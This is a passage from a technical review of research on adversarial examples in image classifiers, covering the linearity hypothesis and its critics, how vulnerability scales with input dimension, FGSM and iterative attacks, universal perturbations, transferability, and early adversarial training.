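Tanay and Griffin, both at University College London, regard the norm as a technicality. Their main objections are to the argument itself.

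The shift of $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of pixels, $n$, but the original score, $w \cdot x$, may grow just as fast. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, $w \cdot x$ is also proportional to $n$, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

To demonstrate this, they trained a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s on 28 × 28 MNIST digits, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation. They added a little random noise to both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, or some 40 grey levels. The large images were hardly any easier to attack, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

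Their next objection is that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. To show this, they made two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the noisy half and nearly uniform on the other. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the black or white half mid-grey, and then a person can't tell which class the image belongs to either. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not always enough to produce adversarial examples.

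Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that the perturbation that fools a linear model looks different from the one that fools a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a logistic regression, another linear classifier, on 3s and 7s, and wrote that a person would not readily connect the perturbation that fools it with the difference between the two digits. Tanay and Griffin do see the connection, because the perturbation looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. It is also plainly visible when added to a digit, while the perturbation that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. Tanay and Griffin conclude that the failure of a linear model on MNIST does little to explain why deep networks fail.

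### How far the score lies from the boundary

Tanay and Griffin are right that the size of the shift settles nothing on its own. A linear classifier with the score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ changes its label when the shift exceeds $|g(x)|$, so the smallest budget that works is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_1} = \frac{|g(x)|}{mn}.$$

If $|g(x)|$ grows in proportion to $n$, the number of pixels does not affect $\varepsilon^*$. This happens with the enlarged digits, because interpolation gives each new pixel much the same evidence as its neighbours. It also happens with the half-black and half-white images, for which $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.5 at any resolution. If $|g(x)|$ grows more slowly than $n$, larger images are easier to attack.

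The best reply to Tanay and Griffin is that the score need not grow as fast as the change an attacker can make to it. Suppose a classifier has $n$ inputs and each carries only a little evidence, with an average value of $3/\sqrt{n}$ in one class and $-3/\sqrt{n}$ in the other, plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up all the inputs gets a total signal of $3\sqrt{n}$ against total noise of $\sqrt{n}$, so it is right about 99.9% of the time whatever $n$ is. An attacker who shifts every input by $3/\sqrt{n}$ in the wrong direction removes the signal and leaves the classifier guessing. That takes a shift of 0.11 with as many inputs as MNIST and 0.008 with as many as ImageNet, far below the noise in each input.

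Real images lie between these extremes. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in the enlarged digits, but the evidence for a class is rarely as obvious as half a picture turning white.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a similar case in which a linear model predicts a number from many weakly informative features. An attacker with an L∞ budget of $\delta$ can add exactly $\delta \lVert w \rVert_1$ to the size of the error. As the number of features grows, the ordinary squared error falls towards zero while the squared error under attack grows without limit. Part of this effect comes from the scaling, because the features shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while $\delta$ stays fixed. The perturbation therefore eventually becomes larger than the features.

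Even for linear models, the effect of dimension depends on the norm. In another example, Ribeiro and Schön used the model with the smallest L2 norm among those that fit the training data. Adding features made it more vulnerable to L∞ attacks but less vulnerable to L2 attacks. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives an upper bound on the error that L∞ attacks cause in such models, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

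Tanay and Griffin's own later experiments considerably weaken the objection about appearance. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and trained the SVM again. With suitable regularization, which penalizes large weights, little changed. Without it, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weight vector was almost perpendicular to the difference between the two average images. Barely perceptible, noise-like perturbations could then change its labels.

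Weak regularization had the same effect on the 3s and 7s. At one of the weakest settings, the weight vector made an angle of about 83° with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. If the boundary passes midway between these averages, each average is about eight times closer to the boundary than it would be at an angle of zero. Tanay and Griffin attribute this to the decision boundary tilting.

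A linear classifier can therefore fail much as GoogLeNet does. This supports the weaker 2014 claim, that a simple linear model "can have adversarial examples" if it has enough inputs. The stronger claim is that linear behaviour in high dimensions "is sufficient to cause" them. If this applies to every linear classifier, the half-black and half-white images refute it. The SVMs with imperceptible adversarial examples had also overfitted their training data, and Goodfellow and colleagues had said that overfitting wasn't needed to explain adversarial examples.

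### Growth with the square root of the dimension

The formula $\varepsilon m n$ suggests that the shift is proportional to the number of pixels, but this assumes that the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that it doesn't. The usual way to initialize a network gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals neither explode nor fade on their way through the layers. For a single unit connected to every pixel, a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and therefore

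$$\varepsilon m n \approx \varepsilon \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\, n = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ held fixed, the shift is about 14 times as large for an ImageNet photograph as for an MNIST image. The original formula with a constant $m$ would make it 192 times as large.

The same calculation answers Tanay and Griffin's first objection, at least for an untrained network. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so the positive and negative contributions to the score $w \cdot x$ mostly cancel. The score stays about the same size as the number of dimensions $n$ grows, while the adversarial shift increases with $\sqrt{n}$.

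Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. A small L∞ attack raises the loss by approximately $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, which depends on the size of the gradient's entries. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over the active paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With $n$ input pixels and one hidden layer of $h$ units, each pixel has $h$ paths to the logit, each with an expected squared contribution of about $1/(nh)$. If the paths are uncorrelated, these squares add up to $1/n$, so the width $h$ cancels. The same cancellation happens in deeper networks. Each entry of the gradient therefore has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the $n$ entries give an L1 norm proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

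The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The network consists of layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice.
- Each ReLU outputs zero half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The weights have an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and the weights leading into the same unit are uncorrelated.
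- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. This is exactly true of fully connected networks and nearly true of convolutional ones, apart from the edges of the image.

Standard initialization satisfies the assumptions about the weights, and the assumption about ReLUs is usually a good approximation. Training breaks these assumptions because it makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. It also describes only how steep the loss is, but whether a label changes also depends on how far the correct logit is ahead of the others.

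The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. They tested these networks with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a grey level. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt{n}$ after training. The networks became more vulnerable as the images grew, although their accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size.

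Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against its current state, weakened this dependence. When this training was strong enough, the dependence disappeared, but accuracy had already begun to fall. Growth with $\sqrt{n}$ is thus a tendency of ordinary training that a different training procedure can counteract.

### Enlarged images and real detail

Enlarging the images made these convolutional networks more fragile but had almost no effect on Tanay and Griffin's SVM. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, help reconcile the two results. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels and found that ordinarily trained classifiers became far more fragile as the images grew. They also proved that enlarging the images this way does not reduce the best achievable robustness. Every classifier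 for the small images is vulnerable to perturbations with an L2 norm of $\varepsilon$ if and only if every classifier for the enlarged images is vulnerable at $b\varepsilon$, which is the same change per pixel.

One half of this holds because a classifier for the enlarged images can average each block back into one pixel and then apply the small classifier. Averaging shrinks the L2 norm of any perturbation by a factor of at least $b$, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels. Ordinary training evidently does not produce such a classifier. But when Shafahi and colleagues used adversarial training, the L2 norm needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

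In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) suggest why training fails. A digit enlarged from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 has 3,136 pixels, but the digits vary in at most 784 independent directions. The training data never vary in the remaining 2,352 directions, so training leaves the first-layer weights there at their random starting values. Melamed and colleagues prove that these leftover weights make the network's output steep in the unused directions. If half of the hidden units are active, their bound implies that the L2 norm of the gradient in those directions is at least about 0.43 in this example. Starting from smaller random weights, or adding L2 regularization, makes the network more robust.

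A linear SVM has no such leftovers, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. This may be why enlarging the images did not hurt it, though the theorem covers only two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. Something similar could affect images at their original size. Melamed and colleagues find that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

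Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, so that the higher-resolution versions contained more detail. They used photographs of seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. At each resolution they trained 16 models per collection, some with defences, and picked the most robust. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side reduced the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

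The image with 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many pixels. If the lead of the correct class stayed constant, the square-root law would predict a 39-fold drop in the mean squared change. The most robust models showed a smaller drop, which is unsurprising because most of them had undergone adversarial training. Higher resolution made all the undefended networks easier to attack on the food and AI-generated pictures, but the drop ranged from about 6.5-fold to more than 130-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

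## The fast gradient sign method and the evidence from trained networks

The calculation for linear classifiers applies to trained networks only if they are linear enough. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether they are by attacking networks as if they were linear. If the linear explanation is right, this crude attack should work.

### One step on a linearised loss

The attack starts from the approximation $J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. Making the last term as large as possible is the same problem as for a linear score, with the gradient in place of the weight vector, so the solution has the same form:

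$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, however small the pixel's entry in the gradient. This raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, the largest increase possible within the L∞ budget. For an L2 budget, the best step is in the direction of the gradient, $\eta = \varepsilon \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2$.

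For example, a classifier for four-pixel images might give class A the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, with weights $w$ = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and $b = -0.1$. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) belongs to class A. Its score, $w \cdot x + b$, is 0.3, so class A gets a probability of 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is $-(1-0.574)\,w$, or about (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21, 0.21). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to the image. The score drops to −0.1 and the probability of class A to 0.475, so the predicted label changes.

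The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.725 here, and the true loss is 0.744. Despite this error, FGSM still finds the perturbation that raises the loss most within the size limit, because the loss always rises as the score falls. In a deep network, some entries of the gradient may change sign between $x$ and $x + \eta$, and another perturbation may then raise the loss more.

FGSM needs only one gradient, while the 2013 attack ran L-BFGS repeatedly to find the right penalty. But FGSM always makes the largest change allowed, so it doesn't find the smallest perturbation that works. The network may also still classify the result correctly.

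### The 2014 attacks

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$. Goodfellow later explained that the attack changed the network's 32-bit input values by too little to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would therefore undo the attack.

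The error rates in the 2014 paper come from smaller images.

| Model | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, the linear classifier made more mistakes than the maxout network but was less confident in them.

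The MNIST perturbations are easy to see. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the L2 norm of the change is 7, about four times that of the typical 2013 perturbation and two and a half times the distance between the closest 4 and 9. The digits stay legible because the change is spread thinly over the whole image and doesn't add or erase a stroke. On CIFAR-10, preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

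Goodfellow and colleagues regard the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence for linearity. This evidence is fairly weak, because FGSM can succeed even when the loss is quite nonlinear, as long as the step ends at an input the network misclassifies.

### Straight lines in the logits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested linearity more directly by plotting the ten logits of a maxout network along the attack direction. They took an image of a 4 and added the FGSM perturbation at many positive and negative values of $\varepsilon$. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network recognized the 4 only in a narrow range around $\varepsilon = 0$. Outside that range, each wrong label persisted over a wide span of $\varepsilon$, and the predictions became increasingly extreme.

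A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so straight stretches in the plot are expected. The relevant evidence is their length near the image. Farther away, straight lines are inevitable because the network has finitely many linear pieces, and any straight path must eventually stay in one of them. The plot also follows only one image.

Tracking the label as $\varepsilon$ grows gives better evidence against the 2013 idea that adversarial examples fill only small pockets. If they did, the label would switch back and forth. On the linear account, any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one produces an adversarial example, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions.

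### Why models agree on the wrong label

Separately trained models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues extended their explanation of transfer to cover this, suggesting that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data.

To test the idea, the researchers made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an example, they assigned it the same class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

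Agreement of 54.3% is still far more than the one in nine that random errors would give. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time when both were wrong, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so any model that misreads a 4 tends to classify it as a 9. Only the gap of 30 percentage points between the two comparisons with the maxout network favours the linear explanation, and even that is a rough measure because they cover different sets of mistakes. The 2014 paper says only that a significant proportion of the shared mistakes fit the hypothesis.

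### Generative training, ensembles and random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. One was that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to separate the classes, not what real data look like. If so, a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images, should be resistant. They attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify digits. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%. Other generative models might still be resistant, but this result shows that generative training isn't enough by itself.

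The other explanation was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel in an average. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. Attacking the whole ensemble gave an error rate of 91.1%, about the same as for a single network. Examples made for only one of the twelve still fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time. The networks therefore share whatever makes them vulnerable, though they also had the same architecture and training data.

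The linear explanation also predicts that a classifier built from linear parts will be most confident about inputs unlike any it has seen, because a linear score keeps growing with distance from the training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had just used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce images that people can't recognize but that networks label with 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such elaborate searches were unnecessary. They generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

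Adding one gradient step to noise made a network trained on CIFAR-10 give the result a chosen label 75.3% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

These results fit the prediction well, but they concern inputs far from the data. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an L2 norm of about 28, and half of its pixel values are negative, which is impossible in a real image. A network could extrapolate linearly at that distance and still behave quite differently under small perturbations of a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to reject Gaussian noise completely, but one gradient step from the noise could still fool it.

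### Many small steps

If the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget, taking many small steps should gain an attacker little over taking one large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the comparison that tests this. Their basic iterative method repeats FGSM with a small step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

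$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping returns each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and keeps the image valid.

A two-pixel example shows how iterating can help. Suppose that changing the pixels by $a\varepsilon$ and $b\varepsilon$, with $a$ and $b$ each between −1 and 1, raises the loss by $3a + b - 2\max(0, a+b-1)$. At the start, both entries of the gradient are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1) and raises the loss by 2. The iterative method, which changes $a$ and $b$ by 0.25 at each step, starts in the same direction. Once $a + b$ exceeds 1, raising $b$ lowers the loss, so the method lowers $b$ while still raising $a$. It reaches (1, 0), where the loss has risen by 3, the maximum within the budget.

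Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a later Google classifier for ImageNet that had no defences. They also tried an iterative attack that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly. Each figure comes from a random sample of 102 images, 72% to 85% of which the network classified correctly before the attack.

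| $\varepsilon$ in grey levels | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |

With samples this small, differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the attacks is clearer in top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. At $\varepsilon = 16$, it was 58.8% under FGSM, 31.4% under the basic iterative method and 1.0% under the attack that targets the least likely class.

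The FGSM column fits the linear explanation least well. Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attack on all 50,000 validation images and found the same pattern. A budget of two grey levels halved the accuracy, which then stayed roughly constant until $\varepsilon = 32$. It approached zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognize the pictures either. If the loss were linear, a budget of 16 would raise it eight times as much as a budget of 2 and cause many more errors. The linear approximation is evidently good enough to halve the accuracy with a change of two grey levels, but the gradient at the original image soon becomes a poor guide as the change grows.

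Kurakin and colleagues then printed the adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. At $\varepsilon = 16$, this restored the correct label for 12.5% of the successful FGSM images, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method and 72.2% of those from the least-likely-class attack. FGSM seems to exploit a coarse weakness that survives changes in lighting and angle, as one would expect from the linear account. The extra damage from the iterative attacks depends on finer detail.

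The standard iterative attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It uses the same update as the basic iterative method but starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability.

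PGD's advantage over FGSM depends on the perturbation budget and the network. Mądry and colleagues found that for small $\varepsilon$ the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Even at the larger budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a single FGSM step cut the accuracy of their undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, which left little room for PGD to lower it further.

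Even so, the loss was far from linear at such budgets. On a linear loss, every run of PGD would end in the same corner of the allowed box. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses were very similar, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped between them. Some successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient, so under the linear approximation they would have lowered the loss.

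### Imitating another image

An attacker can ask for more than a wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one image so that its representation inside the network resembled that of an unrelated image. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of activations in some layer, $x_s$ the source image and $x_g$ the "guide" to imitate. They solved

$$\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_s \rVert_\infty < \delta,$$

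usually with $\delta$ set to 10 grey levels. The target network was CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. On 100 random pairs, the altered image never kept the source's label and received the guide's label 95% of the time, although the guide was invisible in it.

Sabour and colleagues used this attack to test the linear explanation. They replaced $\phi(x)$ with its linear approximation around the source image, solved the optimization problem again and measured how close the resulting image came to the guide inside the real network. The image never got closer than 80% of the original distance. The full optimization reduced the distance to 50% or less in most layers, and to 12% in the last hidden layer with $\delta = 10$, so linearity can't account for these perturbations.

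The result is weaker evidence against the original claim than it may seem. Imitating the guide in the last hidden layer means matching 4,096 activations at once, while an ordinary attack only has to raise one wrong logit above the correct one. A linear approximation may therefore be accurate enough for an ordinary attack even if it is too crude for matching all those activations.

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active, so Sabour and colleagues counted how many active units an image and its adversarial version share. For ordinary label-changing attacks like those of 2013, the overlap was 94% in the first convolutional layer, 70% in the fifth and 39% in the last hidden layer. Even these attacks therefore cross many boundaries between regions where the network is linear. For the imitation attack, the overlap in the last hidden layer was 12%.

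The imitation attack also worked on networks with random weights. With random orthonormal weights, the distance in the last hidden layer again fell to 12% of the original. This vulnerability must therefore come at least partly from the architecture rather than from training.

### One perturbation for thousands of images

A linear classifier with two classes has the same gradient direction everywhere, so one perturbation works on every image of a class. The 2014 paper claimed that networks behave similarly and that, because the direction of a perturbation matters most, "adversarial perturbations generalize across different clean examples". Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested how well such perturbations generalize on ImageNet in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016).

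The algorithm builds a single perturbation $v$ from 10,000 training images. It adds the current $v$ to each image in turn. If the network's label doesn't change, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that changes it, adds this to $v$, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. It goes through the images repeatedly until $v$ changes the labels of enough of them.

The finished perturbations, limited to 10 grey levels, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The one made for VGG-19 also transferred to the other five networks, changing more than half of the labels in each. On CaffeNet, a random vector changed 10% of the labels, compared with 85% for a universal perturbation of the same L2 norm.

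The same experiment shows that the 2014 claim was too simple. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image to the other images, it fooled the network on far fewer of them than the universal perturbation did. The researchers also made five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images, and these were almost perpendicular to each other.

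The researchers calculated the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images to see what the images have in common. Each of these perturbations is perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, so together they show how the boundary is oriented around different images. For a linear classifier with two classes, they would all lie on one line. In CaffeNet, they lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of the input. A random vector from a 100-dimensional part of this subspace fooled the network on 38% of new images.

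However, a comparison with two classes is not a fair test of the linear explanation. In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$, and these differences can span up to 999 dimensions. A subspace with hundreds of dimensions is therefore compatible with nearly linear behaviour. It is equally compatible with curved boundaries that bend in similar ways around different images.

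### How much two models share

Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions fool a network. Their method relies on the linear approximation. Suppose the best L2 step raises the loss five times as much as needed to change the label. A direction then needs only a fifth of that effect, so the cosine of its angle with the gradient must be at least 0.2. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most $1/0.2^2 = 25$ such directions. They constructed these directions and tested them on MNIST networks with an L2 budget of 5.

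| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The directions come from a linear approximation, so their success at this distance is good evidence that the approximation roughly holds, at least for the fully connected networks. Tramèr and colleagues see this as further support for the view that networks generalize in an "overly linear fashion". Far fewer directions worked on the convolutional networks, which are closer to those used in practice, and an L2 budget of 5 is large for MNIST.

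Two further attacks on the fully connected network tested linearity more strictly. The first took account of the loss's curvature at the image. A ReLU network has no curvature except at its kinks, so the researchers replaced the ReLUs with smooth units for this attack. The best perturbation hardly changed, so the loss had little curvature there. The second attack searched only the region around each image in which the ReLU network is exactly linear, and it found adversarial examples for 93% of the test images. Linear behaviour is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, at least for this network. But only 17% of the examples from this attack transferred to the second network, compared with 95% for the ordinary gradient step.

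To transfer between networks, a perturbation evidently has to go further than the nearest mistake. In the adversarial direction, an undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was on average 0.32 closer or farther. A perturbation about a fifth larger than needed to fool the first network should therefore usually fool both. This fits the sharp rise in transfer when Szegedy's group enlarged its perturbations.

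The boundaries of different models were also close together in non-adversarial directions, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. This fits the 2014 suggestion that models trained on the same task learn similar functions. To test a crude linear version of that suggestion, Tramèr and colleagues shifted 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. A shift with an L2 norm of 4 reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39% and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, while a convolutional network still classified 76% of the digits correctly.

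They also constructed a case in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in each image to have the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier can't use this clue because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can use the product of the two. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations no longer transferred between them, whereas more than 60% had on the ordinary digits. Transfer therefore requires the models to rely on the same patterns in the data, not just to be vulnerable. Later feature-based theories develop this idea.

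### Goodfellow's later statements

Goodfellow kept defending the linear explanation for several years, in gradually more modest terms. The 2014 abstract calls linearity the "primary cause" of the vulnerability. In his 2015 article on misconceptions about adversarial examples, Goodfellow lists as a myth the idea that "extreme non-linearity" causes them. He replies that deep models behave too linearly, and that this explains "many of the mistakes" they make on adversarial and rubbish inputs. As evidence, he shows logits that become straight lines as the input moves far from a picture of a car, and mentions a network that confidently classified about 70% of random noise samples as horses.

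In slides from September 2017, Goodfellow still contrasted adversarial examples arising from overfitting with those arising from "excessive linearity", and called modern networks "very piecewise linear". By then he had co-written the paper on iterative attacks and the one on transfer.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow no longer argues that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. He uses a linear model only to illustrate transfer, showing that two logistic regressions learn similar weights from different sets of 3s and 7s. He calls the contest over small perturbations a "toy game" for basic research. He says he had hoped that a simple method would win it and also protect against attacks outside the permitted perturbations, but the best results had come from training directly against the attack. His suggestions for future defences include smoothing the training labels and regularizing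 the logits, but not the more nonlinear models that he and his co-authors had called for in 2014.

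## Adversarial training from the first trials to multi-step attacks

Szegedy and colleagues first tried training a network on its own adversarial examples in 2013, when they discovered the imperceptible attack. They mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They compared the method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which engineers find training images that the model gets wrong and emphasize them in the next round of training. An attack can supply such images continually. Engineers already trained networks on deformed copies of images, but this was less efficient because the copies were very similar to each other and didn't adapt to what the network had learned.

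### The 2013 pool

The test network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. The researchers trained it on MNIST images and a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing a random part of the pool with new examples to keep up with the changing network. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size has an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

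The error fell only when the researchers perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. They kept a separate pool of perturbed examples for each layer and used it to train all the layers above. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help far more than perturbing the input. They reported a gain in accuracy on ordinary digits, not in resistance to attack.

The method was too slow for larger problems because L-BFGS needs many gradients to produce a single adversarial example. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this slowness was one reason nobody had shown that adversarial training could improve on dropout on a leading benchmark.

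### Half clean loss, half FGSM loss

FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so Goodfellow's group could make new adversarial examples at every training step. Writing $\theta$ for the network's weights, they minimized

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the original image and its adversarial version equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value.

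For logistic regression, the effect of training on the adversarial term can be worked out exactly. Label the two classes $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and call $y(w \cdot x + b)$ the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is $\zeta(-y(w \cdot x + b))$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$. Its gradient with respect to the image is a negative multiple of $y\,w$, so the FGSM perturbation is $\eta = -\varepsilon\, y\,\text{sign}(w)$. Since $y^2 = 1$, the margin becomes

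$$y\big(w \cdot (x + \eta) + b\big) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

and training on the worst case means minimizing the average of

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big).$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with $y$ multiplying the penalty too. This must be a slip, since it would reward large weights whenever $y = -1$.)

The result resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss. But adversarial training puts the penalty inside $\zeta$, so its effect depends on the margin. For the earlier four-pixel classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ is 0.4.

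| Margin | Ordinary loss | Loss under FGSM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.405 | 0.398 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.744 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

L1 weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.4 in every row. Under adversarial training, the penalty almost disappears once the classifier is confident and right. If the classifier can't fit the data, the penalty stays near its full size and makes the fit worse.

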